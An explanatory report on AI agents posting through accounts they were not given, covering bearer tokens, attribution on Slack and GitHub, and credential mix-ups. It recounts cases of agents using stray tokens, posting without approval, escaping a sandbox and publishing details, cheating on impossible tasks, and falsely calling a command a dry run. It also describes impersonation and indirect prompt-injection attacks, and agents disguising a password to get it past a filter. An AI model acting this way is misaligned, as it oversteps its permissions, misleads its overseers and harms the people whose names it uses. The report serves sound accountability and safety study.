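# When an AI agent posts under the wrong account: identity, credentials and accountability on shared systems

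## What does it mean for an AI agent to act through an account?

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in steps by calling software tools, with little or no human input between steps. Many of those tools write to shared infrastructure, meaning systems that many people and programs write to at once, such as code repositories, chat workspaces and bug trackers. These systems generally take messages only from accounts, and each account belongs to a person or organisation, called the account holder. So an agent has to post through an account, and the account's name is usually what other people see.

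Software posted to shared systems long before there were AI agents. For example, a build program posts in a chat channel that last night's tests failed, or a calendar program sends everyone a meeting reminder. A programmer decided beforehand what these messages would contain and where they would go. An agent works out both from an instruction in ordinary language, and the account holder may not see the message before it is posted.

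### From request to publication

In this hypothetical example, Ruth, who manages a payments team, asks an agent to tell the payments channel on Slack, a workplace chat service, that the test server will be down from three to four. Ruth is the agent's principal here, the person on whose behalf it acts. Her employer set up the agent and runs it, which makes the employer its operator.

The agent starts with a list of tools. Many agents get that list through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models to outside software. Its main developer kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the notes to its July release (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Slack runs a tool server that follows the standard, and lists Claude, Perplexity and Cursor among the AI products that can connect to it. One of the server's tools sends a message, and another prepares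 a draft for the user to review.

Ruth does not say which tool to use. The Model Context Protocol specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model picks one based on the conversation and fills in the details. The result is a short structured request. The sample in the July release notes uses a tool called "search" to look for otters. Ruth's request would name the sending tool and give a channel and a text. The request also includes the name and version of the application that sent it, but none of the required fields records who gave the task or what that person asked for.

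At this stage the application may show Ruth the message and wait for her to agree. Under the specification, "there SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny a tool call. But in a technical standard "should" marks a recommendation, not a requirement. The specification also leaves the design of the user interface to the application's developer, so not every application asks for confirmation.

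The request also needs a credential, such as a password or key, to prove that it comes from a given account. Here the tool attaches a token, a string of characters that works as a credential for whoever holds it. Slack issued Ruth's token some weeks ago, when she connected the agent and clicked through a consent screen. The token has scopes, which specify the actions it permits. According to Slack's *Scopes*, an app starts with no access and can do only what its scopes allow. The scope for sending messages is called chat:write.

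Slack now checks which account the request comes from. This is called authentication, and it is a weaker check than it sounds when it relies on a token. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard for such tokens, defines a bearer token as one that any holder can use in the same way as any other holder, without also proving possession of a secret key. Authentication therefore establishes only that the request carries Ruth's token, and the result is the same whether Ruth, her agent, a colleague's agent or a thief sent it.

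The next step is authorisation, which is permission to do a particular thing. Slack checks the request against the token's scope and Ruth's own access in the workspace, so her token cannot be used to post to a channel she has not joined. On GitHub, where many programmers keep and discuss their code, a token likewise gives an app no more access than the token's owner has, and scopes can only narrow that access. A junior employee's token can therefore give only limited access, while an administrator's may cover most of the company's code.

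The platform checks only this technical permission, which is easy to confuse with a person's actual consent. Jones and Hardt's standard defines three error codes, for a malformed request, an expired or otherwise invalid token, and a token whose scope is too narrow. If the token is valid and its scope is sufficient, the server carries out the request. Slack's *chat.postMessage method*, which documents the command for posting a message, lists several dozen more specific errors, including ones for an archived channel, a locked thread, too many attachments and an app that posts too fast, but none for a message that the account holder did not want.

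The information in the request could hardly show whether Ruth approved this message. She consented once, to an app that sends messages, before this message existed. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity, contrasts this with older software, where a button click or menu choice is a clear, auditable sign of what the user wants. An agent has to work that out from a sentence, a forwarded email or a voice recording, none of which contains a consent signal that a machine can read.

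Under Slack's written rules, an app may make its messages look as though a user wrote them, with that user's name and photo, only if the user gives permission, and the messages should never surprise that user. Slack can check part of this because the feature requires an extra scope, but it can't check whether a message surprises the user.

Slack then publishes the message under the name determined by the token. *Bot and user tokens explained* (Ussery, 2026) describes the two kinds of token that Slack issues. A message sent with a bot token appears under the app's name. With a user token, Slack treats the action as if the user had performed it and puts the user's name on the message. Both kinds can carry chat:write, so the same message about the test server could appear under Ruth's name or the app's. Slack's tool server for AI products sends messages with user tokens, so Ruth's notice appears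 under her name.

Attribution means establishing who or what was behind an action, and most readers do it by looking at the name at the top of a post. Some platforms provide more information. When an app comments for a user, GitHub shows the user's picture with the app's badge over it, and its audit log lists the user as the actor but records that the request came through an app's token. A reader can tell from the badge that software was involved, but not whether the user asked for the comment. Other platforms often provide less. South reports that systems often log an agent's calls in a form that nobody can distinguish from the user's own. Engineers call this design impersonation, as opposed to delegation, in which the receiving system sees both the user and the agent.

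### Four questions to ask of any post

A single message can thus have several parties behind it, and it helps to ask about them separately:

- Who asked for it?
- Who composed it?
- Whose credential carried it?
- Whose name do readers see?

Asking an agent to post something is different from giving it a task during which it posts. Who wrote the post matters because readers take a first-person sentence as testimony. If the notice under Ruth's name includes "I checked with the infrastructure team", her colleagues will assume that Ruth checked.

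The platform can identify the credential used to make a post, and anyone can read the name on it. Evidence of who asked for the post and who wrote it is usually in the conversation between the user and the agent, which the post's readers and the platform's administrators may not be able to see.

In Ruth's case the answers are consistent. A colleague who replies to suggest a different hour reaches the person who wanted the notice and can change it. Now suppose that Tom, who works on another team, asks an agent to find out why a test keeps failing. The agent runs on a shared machine where Ruth once left her token for the company's bug tracker. It finds that a third team's careless change caused the failure, and it uses Ruth's token to post a comment saying so on the bug report, although Tom only wanted an answer in his own window.

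| | Ruth's notice about the server | The comment on the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for it? | Ruth | Nobody (Tom asked for a diagnosis) |
| Who composed it? | The agent | The agent |
| Whose credential carried it? | Ruth's | Ruth's |
| Whose name do readers see? | Ruth's | Ruth's |

Only the top row differs. Everything a platform can check is the same in both the case that went wrong and the one that went right. When the third team objects to the comment, it will complain to Ruth, who has never heard of the test, and Tom may not know the comment exists.

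### Wrong account, missing permission, wrong audience

The agent made two errors when it commented on the bug report. It used an account unrelated to Tom's task, and nobody had agreed to any comment. Either error can occur without the other, though people tend to group them under a phrase like "the agent posted something it shouldn't have".

An agent can post an otherwise correct message from the wrong account. Suppose Tom asks it to publish the finished release notes in the company's announcements channel from the release team's bot account. The agent publishes the right text in the right channel, but uses Ruth's token. Tom was entitled to have the notes published, but not from Ruth's account.

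An agent can use the right account and reach the right readers but still lack permission to post. Suppose Ruth asks an agent to draft a reply to a question in the payments channel and says she will look at it before it goes out. The agent uses the sending tool instead of the drafting tool, and the reply appears in the channel under her name. Ruth had connected her account for this kind of task and intended the reply for these readers, but she had not approved the message.

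An agent can post a message to the wrong audience even when its author has approved every word. For example, Ruth might approve a note about a colleague's sick leave for a private channel of three managers, and the agent might post it from her account to the whole department.

*Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* (Heaton, 2026) retells a similar case. Shane Mac, the chief executive of a software company, set up a personal finance agent with read-only access to his own bank accounts. The agent was supposed to post its reports, which only he was meant to see, in "My Personal Exec Team", a group chat that he kept for his agents. On its first monthly run, it posted the report to the "Exec-team" channel in his company's Slack, showing his balance, his savings and his biggest expenses of the month. The head of product evidently took the post for Mac's own, because he wrote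 to say he thought Mac had meant to post the company's bank balance.

The case is an imperfect example. Mac had connected his work Slack to a different agent, and the finance agent could reach it only because all his agents shared the same connections. Still, he had asked for the report, and the mistake his colleagues saw was that it went to the wrong place. His one technical precaution, read-only access, limited what the agent could do at the bank but not where it could write.

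It is useful to distinguish misdirected messages from unapproved ones, even though in a loose sense nobody approved a misdirected message for the people who received it, because a check that catches one error can miss another. A confirmation box that showed Ruth only the text would have stopped the unapproved reply. It would not have stopped the sick-leave note, whose text was exactly as she wanted but which was sent to the wrong people, or release notes being posted under the wrong name.

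### Why "public" includes an internal forum

In this report, an unauthorised public message is one sent without approval from anyone entitled to give it, and visible to people other than the person who assigned the task. A message can be public without being on the open internet. Slack similarly calls a channel public if ordinary members of the workspace can find and join it, though outsiders generally cannot see it.

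The boundary falls at the person who gave the task because that person is the last one who can discard the agent's work before anyone else sees it. While a diagnosis is only in Tom's window, he can correct it, ignore it or ask for another. Once it is on the bug report, other people can read it, answer it and act on it, and they will treat it as a statement by whoever's name is attached. This applies to a company forum with forty readers as well as a website with forty thousand. By the same test, a direct message to a single colleague counts as public, but a note that only Tom can open does not. The number of readers affects how much damage a message does. As far as Heaton's account goes, Mac's bank report never left the company, and the people who saw it were the ones he works with every day.

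## How does an agent end up posting under the wrong account?

Tom's agent could comment on the bug report as Ruth because she had once left a token on a shared machine. An agent can also post under the wrong account by running inside somebody's logged-in session, using the wrong one of two logins on a laptop, working through an account that a whole department shares, or following a stranger's instructions. Or an outsider can steal the login and post without the agent. The error occurs at a different step each time, but readers often still see a familiar name above a message that person did not send.

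### A login the agent inherits

People stay logged in to many services on the computers they work on. An agent started on one of these computers can use those logins, because it runs the same programs as the person and those programs look for credentials in the same places. Credentials that an agent can use for this reason are inherited credentials. The mistake happens before the task begins, when someone starts the agent without deciding what it may do with each login.

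*AI Agent Filed an Issue As Me*, by a developer who writes as nibzard, describes one case in detail. nibzard was writing firmware, the basic software that runs a device, for the ESP32-P4 chip and testing it in Wokwi, a hardware simulator. The firmware stalled during startup, although a simple demo program ran fine. nibzard left Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to work on the problem overnight in a virtual machine, with nobody approving its steps. Codex had access to Wokwi's command-line tool, some tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, and gh, GitHub's command-line tool, which was logged in as nibzard.

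Codex got stuck at the same point as nibzard. It then used gh to open an issue, GitHub's term for a bug report or request, in Wokwi's repository under nibzard's name. The report was reasonable and included steps to reproduce the fault and logs from both the failing firmware and the working demonstration, but nibzard had never approved it.

Uri Shaked, who maintains Wokwi, replied to ask whether nibzard had solved the problem. nibzard explained that Codex had been running unattended and had filed the issue because it had access to gh. Shaked was friendly and wrote that Wokwi wanted to learn how people use it with AI coding agents. nibzard has since closed the issue and attributes the good outcome to luck, since another maintainer might have called the report spam or banned the account.

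According to nibzard, the agent's permission to run commands had also become permission to speak in public. It covered testing firmware in the emulator, loading it onto a device and opening an issue in someone else's project. The gh tool also opened the issue without a preview or a confirmation prompt.

That explains why Codex was able to file the report, but nibzard's own instructions probably help explain why it did. nibzard writes of wanting the agent to escalate problems when it was stuck, and programmers commonly do that by filing a bug report with the people who make the tool. nibzard's suggested remedies include a separate account for the agent and a rule that agents draft and humans publish. The separate account would have changed the name on the report, but only the drafting rule would have kept it from being posted. nibzard is the only source for this story.

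Another developer, kody-w, took weeks to find out that an agent had posted from their account. kody-w (2026) reports in *The Attribution Problem* that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote 338 lines of code for Gastown, an open-source program for managing several agents at once, and then opened a pull request (a proposal to merge a change into a project) from kody-w's account. Gastown merged the change on January 25, 2026. kody-w had never contributed to the project, and learned of the change when someone on GitHub praised the "nice dark mode PR" (kody-w, 2026, *My AI Contributed to Open Source Without Telling Me*). The pull request's description included the line "Generated with Claude Code", but the list of contributors credits the change only to kody-w.

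Agents that operate a web browser by clicking and typing also inherit logins. In *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents*, a threat analysis from Microsoft, Jones, Severi and colleagues (2025) explain that such an agent typically works in the user's session, with the cookies that keep the user logged in, and does not have to log in again between tasks. They conclude that the systems receiving the agent's clicks cannot reliably distinguish them from the user's.

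### A credential the agent finds

An agent without a suitable login may find one in a configuration file, a script or an old chat message. The error then occurs mid-task, when the agent attaches the credential to a request. Tools usually attach an inherited login automatically, but an agent that finds a token has to read it and use it, as Tom's agent did with Ruth's. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has also used credentials that nobody gave it, which raises the separate question of why a model would do so.

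Readers see the name of the token's owner, who may have no connection with the task. nibzard could guess at once where the bug report had come from, but Ruth would have no such clue because she had not started an agent.

### Two logins on one laptop

An agent can also use the wrong login when its user has set up several correctly. Suppose Ruth has two GitHub accounts, ruth-work and ruth-home. Her company maintains a public project that she contributed to from ruth-home before she joined the company, so both accounts can write to it. She asks an agent on her laptop to fix a bug in the project and open a pull request.

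The agent does this in three steps. It records the change as a commit in git, the program that keeps the history of the code. It pushes (uploads) the commit to GitHub. Then it opens the pull request with gh. Each step takes Ruth's identity from a different place.

Git records a commit's author only as text, copying a name and an email address from its settings. According to Git's manual, the name has no effect on authentication. GitHub then credits the commit to whichever account has registered that email address, as GitHub's *Troubleshooting commits* explains. Ruth set up git with her work address, so GitHub shows the commit as ruth-work's without checking that ruth-work was involved.

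The push does need a credential. When Git connects over HTTPS, it can get one from a credential helper, a program that stores logins. Git tries multiple helpers in turn and stops once it has a username and a valid password. By default, it ignores the part of the web address that identifies the repository, so it uses one stored login for every project on github.com. Ruth saved her login while working on a hobby project, so Git pushes the commit as ruth-home.

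The project now contains a commit by ruth-work that ruth-home pushed. Both records are accurate, since the author's name is stored in the commit and the pusher is the account that logged in. The list of commits shows ruth-work as the author. To find out who pushed the commit, a reader can open the separate activity view, which links pushes to authenticated users, as GitHub's *Using the activity view to see changes to a repository* explains.

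For the pull request, gh uses its own stored logins. Since version 2.40.0, it can hold several accounts for the same site, but only one is active at a time, and a new login becomes the active one. Ruth last logged in as ruth-home, so the pull request comes from ruth-home. *Multiple Accounts with the CLI*, GitHub's note on that version, explains that the developers chose not to make gh switch accounts based on the folder or repository.

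Inside a repository, GitHub's command-line tool, gh, detects which platform to use, for example GitHub.com or a company's site on GHE.com, but not which account on that platform. The wording in GitHub's current guide, that gh "automatically detects your intended account", is easy to misread. For two accounts on the same platform, GitHub directs users to the command gh auth switch. That command doesn't change the name and email address in git's settings, and it affects pushes only if gh is also git's credential helper.

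Now suppose that a release script once needed ruth-work's token, so Ruth stored it in GH_TOKEN, an environment variable (a named value that programs can read when they start). According to GitHub's *gh environment*, gh uses GH_TOKEN first, then GITHUB_TOKEN, and both take precedence over stored logins. The pull request therefore comes from ruth-work, even though ruth-home is still the active login. Running gh auth switch would not help while the variable is set.

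| What the agent does | What supplies the identity | Which account it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Commits the change | The email address in git's settings | ruth-work |
| Pushes the commit | The login from git's credential helper | ruth-home |
| Opens the pull request, without GH_TOKEN | The active login in gh | ruth-home |
| Opens the pull request, with GH_TOKEN | The token in the variable | ruth-work |

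The agent's commands may not receive the same environment variables as Ruth's. Codex has a setting that controls which ones they inherit. The same gh command could therefore post as ruth-work when Ruth types it and as ruth-home when the agent runs it. Neither would get a warning, because both logins are valid and both accounts have access to the repository. If it were a private company repository that ruth-home could not open, the command would fail with an error.

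To keep the logins separate, Ruth can put the right username in the repository's web address, or follow GitHub's *Contributing to multiple accounts using HTTPS and personal access tokens* and have git store a separate login for each repository. She can also connect through SSH, using a different key for each account.

Separating an agent's identity from its user's takes two changes, one for the commit and one for the push. *Agent Identity for Git Commits* (Poehnelt, 2026) makes both, giving the agent a bot's name for its commits and the bot's own SSH key for its pushes. The configuration in *Identify Codex CLI Git Commits for an Audit Trail* (Tietze, 2026) sets only the name and email address, using variables that override Git's settings. Commits then list Codex as their author, which helps code reviewers, but the push still uses whatever login Git finds on the laptop.

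People can also mix up accounts earlier, when they first connect an agent to a service. gh catches one version of this mistake. If Ruth starts to change the permissions of ruth-work's token while her browser is logged in as ruth-home, gh detects that the new token is for the wrong account and doesn't store it.

Bold Security's *Account Confusion Risk in Claude Connectors Allows Corporate Data Exfiltration* reports a connection without a comparable check. An employee with both a personal and a work Claude account can connect the company's Slack to either one, and Slack's consent screen looks the same both times. Bold attributes this to Anthropic's servers, which handle the connection for every customer and give Slack the same client identifier each time. Slack can therefore identify the Slack user who agreed, but not the Claude account that will hold the connection. Bold considers an accidental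 mix-up especially likely when someone has personal and work browser profiles open side by side.

Bold is worried about company data reaching personal accounts, and its example covers reading messages, not sending them. But if Ruth's connection also allowed sending, an agent in her personal Claude account could post at work under her usual Slack name, and her colleagues would notice nothing odd. The evidence here comes from Bold, which sells software to detect such connections. Bold describes the problem as a design behaviour, not a bug.

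### One account for many users

A service account is an account made for a program rather than a person. Suppose Ruth's employer gives its agent a single Slack account, called Helper, and lets all four hundred employees ask it to post things. The name on Helper's messages is accurate, but readers cannot tell which employee asked for a message, or whether anyone did. The operator causes this problem by putting everyone's requests behind one credential.

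This also weakens Slack's access controls, because Slack checks Helper's permissions rather than those of the person making the request. If Helper belongs to the executives' channel, a new intern may be able to have it post there, unless the employer has added its own check.

Sharing can also run the other way, with several agents using one person's connections, as Shane Mac's did.

### Instructions from someone else

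The intern's message is an example of the confused deputy problem, in which someone who lacks permission to do something gets a program that has permission, the deputy, to do it for them. The standard example is a compiler, a program that translates code, which is allowed to write to a company's billing file. A customer who cannot write to that file tells the compiler to save its output under the file's name, and the compiler overwrites the bills. Every access check succeeds because the compiler has permission.

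An AI agent is easier to misdirect than a compiler because it takes instructions in ordinary language, and almost anything it reads can contain them. The agent makes its error at the first step, when it mistakes a request from someone other than its principal for one it should carry out. After that, it may still choose the right tool and use the right credential.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied this with agents that had their own accounts. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks working with six agents and trying to make them fail. Each agent had a virtual machine, an email account and access to Discord, a chat service. Four ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Every agent had an owner who controlled its settings, but other people could also write to it. The paper presents eleven case studies and several failed attacks.

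In one case, a researcher asked an agent called Ash for sensitive information about other people, and Ash refused. The researcher then impersonated Ash's owner, Chris, by changing their Discord display name to "Chris" and trying again in the same channel. That failed too, because a Discord user's ID stays the same when their display name changes, and Ash noticed that the ID didn't match Chris's.

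The researcher next opened a private channel with Ash under the same false name. Ash had no access there to the earlier conversation or its own earlier suspicions, and accepted the researcher as Chris without checking the number. On the researcher's instructions, Ash began preparing to shut down its system and deleted the files that held its memory, its tool settings and its records of the people it had dealt with. The researcher was also able to rename Ash and reassign administrative access to it.

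In the paper's eleventh case study, run after the two weeks were over, another researcher, Natalie, used the same trick to make Ash send messages. Posing as Chris, she falsely told Ash that a named man was threatening Chris and others, and asked it to spread the news as widely as it could. Ash emailed its whole contact list. It also tried to post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but failed because of an unrelated suspension. Within minutes, several people in the study were asking about the accusation, which Chris's agent had sent from its own account without Chris's knowledge. Ash's records would presumably have been no help, since as far as Ash could tell the order came from Chris.

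An outsider can also steer an agent without impersonating anyone. A researcher named Negev persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server and to keep a link to it in its memory file. The document was on a GitHub page that Negev could edit. Negev later added "holidays" on which agents were to behave in particular ways, and a list of banned members. When reminded to check the document, Ash emailed another agent to try to persuade it to shut down. When asked to enforce the bans, Ash removed people from the server. It also sent the link to a third agent without being asked.

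In this technique, called indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in material that the agent will read, and the agent follows them. Shapira and colleagues argue that the weakness is structural, because a language model receives its owner's instructions, a stranger's message and a document's contents as one stream of text and has no way of its own to verify which parts carry authority. That seems right about the constitution, which Ash reached through its own memory file. But the Discord impersonation looks easier to prevent, because the owner's identification number was available and Ash had used it in the first channel. The researchers suggest writing that number into the agent's instructions.

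The agents resisted some manipulation. One refused to send Natalie an email with a forged sender address, even after she presented it as a harmless exercise. In another test, a researcher emailed the two Claude agents, claimed to be their owner, Andy, and said that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord account. Both agents correctly rejected the claim. But they checked it by asking for confirmation on Discord, where an impostor in control of the account would have given the same answer as Andy.

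These results can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because Shapira and colleagues did not record every unsuccessful attempt. They set out to show that such failures can happen, which takes only one example of each. Several of the researchers had tried to impersonate an owner before one found the private-channel method. The results also don't show that one model is safer than the other, because the researchers did not run the same tests on both.

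### An account taken over by an outsider

The last possibility is theft. An agent's software has to store its tokens somewhere, and an outsider who gets hold of one can use it without persuading the agent to do anything. The error is in how the software stores or handles the token, and may have nothing to do with any particular message.

Codex had a flaw of this kind. It did not properly check branch names for hidden commands (a branch is a separate line of work within a repository). According to the OECD's *OpenAI Codex Flaw Exposed GitHub Credentials via Command Injection* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents with an AI-generated summary, an attacker could use a specially written branch name to run commands and steal developers' GitHub tokens. OpenAI fixed the flaw after researchers demonstrated the attack.

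A thief could have used a stolen token from any computer until it expired or someone revoked it. If the token's scopes included posting, the thief could have posted under the developer's name. The developer could then have checked everything the agent had done and not found the post, because the agent hadn't sent it.

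## Why do models use credentials that were not given to them?

It is not obvious why an AI model would use somebody else's token when nobody has told it to and it could stop and ask. The clearest cases come from Anthropic, whose staff tried out Claude Opus 4.6 in their own work before its release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on how the company tested the model and what it found, describes two of them.

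### Two tokens at Anthropic

In one case, a user asked the model to make a pull request on GitHub. The model was not logged in and could have asked the user to log in. Instead, it searched an internal system, found a personal access token (which GitHub users create for scripts and tools) that someone had misplaced there, and used it. According to Anthropic, the model was aware that the token belonged to a different user.

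The user had asked for the pull request, so only the account was wrong. Anthropic does not report whether the token's owner found out, or how it determined what the model was aware of. It probably relied on the reasoning the model writes out as it works.

In the other case, the model needed to search Anthropic's internal knowledge base and had no tool for it. It found a Slack token on the computer it was running on and used it to message a Slack bot that answers questions about the knowledge base. The message went to a public channel from the user's account.

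There is a reasonable case that the message was authorised. Anthropic notes that the model had "intentionally been given broad permissions" on that computer. The token belonged to the person the agent was working for, who had apparently chosen to let it act freely, and a question to a company bot could do little harm.

But, as in nibzard's case, the permissions seem to cover running the command but not posting a message in the user's name. The agent also had no search tool. Whether Anthropic had withheld the tool or never set it up, the agent used Slack to get a kind of access that nobody had given it directly. Anthropic doesn't treat the permissions as an excuse either, since it lists both cases as examples of the model acting "irresponsibly" to acquire tokens.

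Both reports came from hundreds of observations that Anthropic collected from its staff. Anthropic also had another model check about 10% of Opus 4.6's actions in internal coding work, and this check found occasional further incidents of Opus 4.6 aggressively acquiring tokens. The two cases were therefore not isolated, but the card doesn't include the number of further incidents, so users can't tell from it how often to expect one.

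### What the model did when a task was impossible

Anthropic had heard enough such anecdotes about Opus 4.6 to build a test for what it calls over-eagerness. In the test, a model performed tasks by operating ordinary programs on a screen. Anthropic altered the computers so that the model could not finish the task in the intended way. A well-behaved model would report the problem to the user. Anthropic also planted an obviously improper way to finish, such as a hidden interface or credentials that would get the model past a login page.

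Opus 4.6 was slightly less likely than Opus 4.5 to take the planted shortcuts, but more likely than earlier models to improvise its own workarounds without asking. When asked to forward an email that was not in the inbox, it sometimes wrote the email itself, using invented information, and sent it. When asked to tag an issue in a repository that did not exist, it created the repository and an issue to tag.

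The invented email is itself unauthorised. The user had agreed to send a particular existing text, but the recipient got a different one that the user had never seen.

Anthropic repeated the test with system prompts, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model, that either encouraged or discouraged over-eager behaviour. Unlike earlier models, Opus 4.6 still improvised when the prompt discouraged it. It was also instructed to use only the on-screen controls, but it frequently bypassed them when they were broken.

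Instructions had more effect in a similar test with impossible coding problems. Opus 4.6 cheated on 50% of them when it had minimal instructions and on 23% when the prompt asked it to say if a task was infeasible. The figures for Opus 4.5 were 55% and 35%. Such a prompt is useful, but operators can't rely on it to prevent cheating.

None of these figures measures how often models use borrowed tokens. The test with planted credentials is the closest to the GitHub case, and Opus 4.6 did slightly better on it than the previous model. That is somewhat reassuring, but a planted shortcut may look like a trap, and Anthropic reports elsewhere in the card that Opus 4.6 can often tell a test from real use even when it does not say so. The improvement may therefore not carry over to real requests, such as the staff member's request for a pull request.

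### Have later models stopped doing it?

Claude Mythos Preview is a more capable model that Anthropic released to a limited group of customers. Anthropic reports that when it lacked Slack or GitHub credentials, it also sometimes searched for them among the resources it could reach. Earlier versions of the model took credentials for messaging services and source control from the memory of other running programs, although Anthropic had deliberately not made these available. The model sometimes tried to get around obstacles even after the surrounding software had explicitly warned it not to.

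Several of the Mythos Preview cases involved publishing. An earlier version posted code-related material it was preparing for an Anthropic employee on a public GitHub page, which the employee had not intended. In another case, a simulated user asked the model to escape from a secured test computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It did both, then posted details of how it had done so on several obscure but public websites without being asked. Earlier versions and the final one very occasionally put confidential information on web pages that outsiders could open, to show it to colleagues inside the company.

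In another case, an agent was instructed to take only read-only actions, but its task required information that it could get only by posting a GitHub comment. It wrote a command to post the comment and added a note falsely describing the command as a dry run. The system refused the command, and the agent then claimed that the attempt had been an accident.

These events were rare. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses from the model) and unauthorised transfers of data in fewer than 0.0002%. But an agent may produce many completions in a single task, so the share of tasks affected could be considerably higher. The 0.01% figure also covers every kind of bypass, not just searches for credentials.

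In the updated over-eagerness test, Mythos Preview improvised less than Opus 4.6 and responded well to prompts that discouraged improvising. Anthropic still judged that Mythos Preview probably posed a greater risk than any model it had released before. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places. People give a more capable agent more access and watch it less closely, so its mistakes can be more serious even if they are less frequent.

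*Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by the commentator thezvi, summarises Anthropic's findings on Claude Opus 4.7, which came out in April 2026. Faced with obstacles, the model took reckless actions noticeably less often than Opus 4.6 but more often than Mythos Preview. It still cheated on 45% of impossible tasks when the prompt didn't discourage cheating.

Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 got around restrictions less often than either Opus 4.7 or Mythos Preview, except for limits on network access, which it got around about as often. Anthropic cautions that the worst examples from Opus 4.8 may look milder partly because fewer staff used the model before release. In one instance, an early version tried to guess the password of the computer's root account, which has full control of the machine.

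Claude Mythos 5, the model on which Fable 5 is based, did about as well as Opus 4.8 and slightly worse than Mythos Preview in tests of its behaviour. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic then rated Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date, meaning the closest to behaving as the company intended, on an automated audit made up of many simulated scenarios.

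Reckless behaviour in general seems to have become less common between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5, although not steadily from one model to the next. It is harder to tell whether models borrow credentials less often, because these comparisons combine borrowed credentials with deleted files, evaded network limits and other misconduct. The amount of internal use also differed between models, and Anthropic did the measuring itself. The improvement is probably real, but the comparisons can't be used to estimate how likely an agent is to use a stray Slack token.

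### METR's catalogue of incidents

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases from several developers in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. In each case, an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR scores the cases for deception and for overreach, which means knowingly going beyond the intended scope of the task. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), overreach includes acquiring or using resources that the agent was not meant to have, so using a borrowed token counts as overreach.

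Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident.

The figure of 25 out of 44 describes only the incidents METR collected, not the chance that an overreaching agent will also deceive its user. METR took 18 incidents from its own tests of what models can do. It had found more than 100 cheating solutions in those tests and included only the ones that looked most interesting in a quick review. An AI agent found another 24 incidents by searching public documents, and companies shared the last two anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. It also did not count how many tasks the agents completed without incident, which is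 needed to calculate a rate.

The public cases also depend on which companies publish them. Of the 24, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. This split reflects the length and candour of Anthropic's cards more than how its models behave compared with others. The catalogue is incomplete even for Anthropic. It includes only one incident from Opus 4.6, so it apparently omits at least one of the two token cases.

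METR says it adds incidents as it finds them, but The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* still gave the count as 44. In the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

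### Passwords at a fictional company

The security firm Irregular looked for similar behaviour in an experiment, published in March 2026 as *Emergent Cyber Behavior*. The agents worked for a made-up company called MegaCorp and ran on publicly available models from leading developers, which the paper does not name.

Two of the agents turned technical documents into LinkedIn posts. The Author wrote a draft, and the Reviewer checked and submitted it. A filter blocked any post that contained a password. Playing a malicious user, Irregular then asked for a post with all the access details from a document that included an administrator's password. The user falsely claimed that management had approved this and that the company would lose money if any details were missing.

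In most runs, the agents refused. In some, the Author persuaded the Reviewer, arguing in one exchange that if management had approved the details, the decision was "above our pay grade". The filter then blocked the post, and in most of these runs the Reviewer gave up. In the others, the two agents disguised the password until the post passed the filter.

The user asked the agents to publish a password, but the agents themselves came up with ways to get it past the filter. They also relied on a claim of approval that they had not checked. Irregular does not report how many runs it did or how many ended in publication, so the test shows only that this can happen.

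Another of Irregular's tests is closer to the GitHub case. An agent running a backup server was told to treat downloads as "highly urgent and important" and not to accept errors. When security software blocked a download, the agent found an administrator's password in an unrelated script. It used the password to turn off the protection and download the file, which was malware. This happened in one run, and Irregular writes that an agent was very likely to refuse when the software blocked the file.

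The instructions in these tests were unusually insistent. The Author could not ask the user any questions and had orders not to stop until the post was published, so it could not go back to the user and ask for a login, as Opus 4.6 should have done. Irregular replies that developers commonly write such instructions because they make agents more successful. That is plausible, though "NEVER STOP BEFORE THIS" is probably at the stronger end of what companies write.

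### Rewards, permissions and authority

Anthropic is fairly confident that Mythos Preview was using unwanted means to complete its users' tasks, rather than to pursue an unrelated hidden goal. Axios describes the same pattern across dozens of AI breaches, in which agents improvised ways to meet objectives that people had set. But this does not explain why agents would use other people's credentials to do so.

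One explanation is that training rewards finished tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the task is to open a pull request and the grader checks only whether the pull request exists, an attempt that uses a stranger's token gets full marks, while one that stops to ask for a login gets none. After enough such tasks, the model will tend to look for a token, even though nobody intended to teach it that.

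Some evidence from training fits this explanation. In about 0.2% of training episodes for Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw the model expand its own access when something blocked it. In about 0.05% of episodes, the model tried to get around network restrictions. It usually failed, and whenever it succeeded, it used the access only for its task. Anthropic changed the training several times to address such behaviour and reports that the final version is greatly improved.

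This shows that training can reduce the behaviour, but not that rewards created it. Models first learn from human writing, much of it by programmers and security researchers who treat access restrictions as problems to solve, and they may pick up the habit there. Irregular offers a version of this explanation, observing that an "access denied" message stops a typical employee but makes a security researcher look more closely, and that agents often respond like the researcher. Rewards could then strengthen a habit the model already had.

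Generously rewarding models in training for stopping to ask would reduce their use of tokens that were not given to them, but it would probably also make them ask permission more often to do what the user had just told them to do. Staff and outside testers complained that Opus 4.8 stopped too early and asked unnecessary questions.

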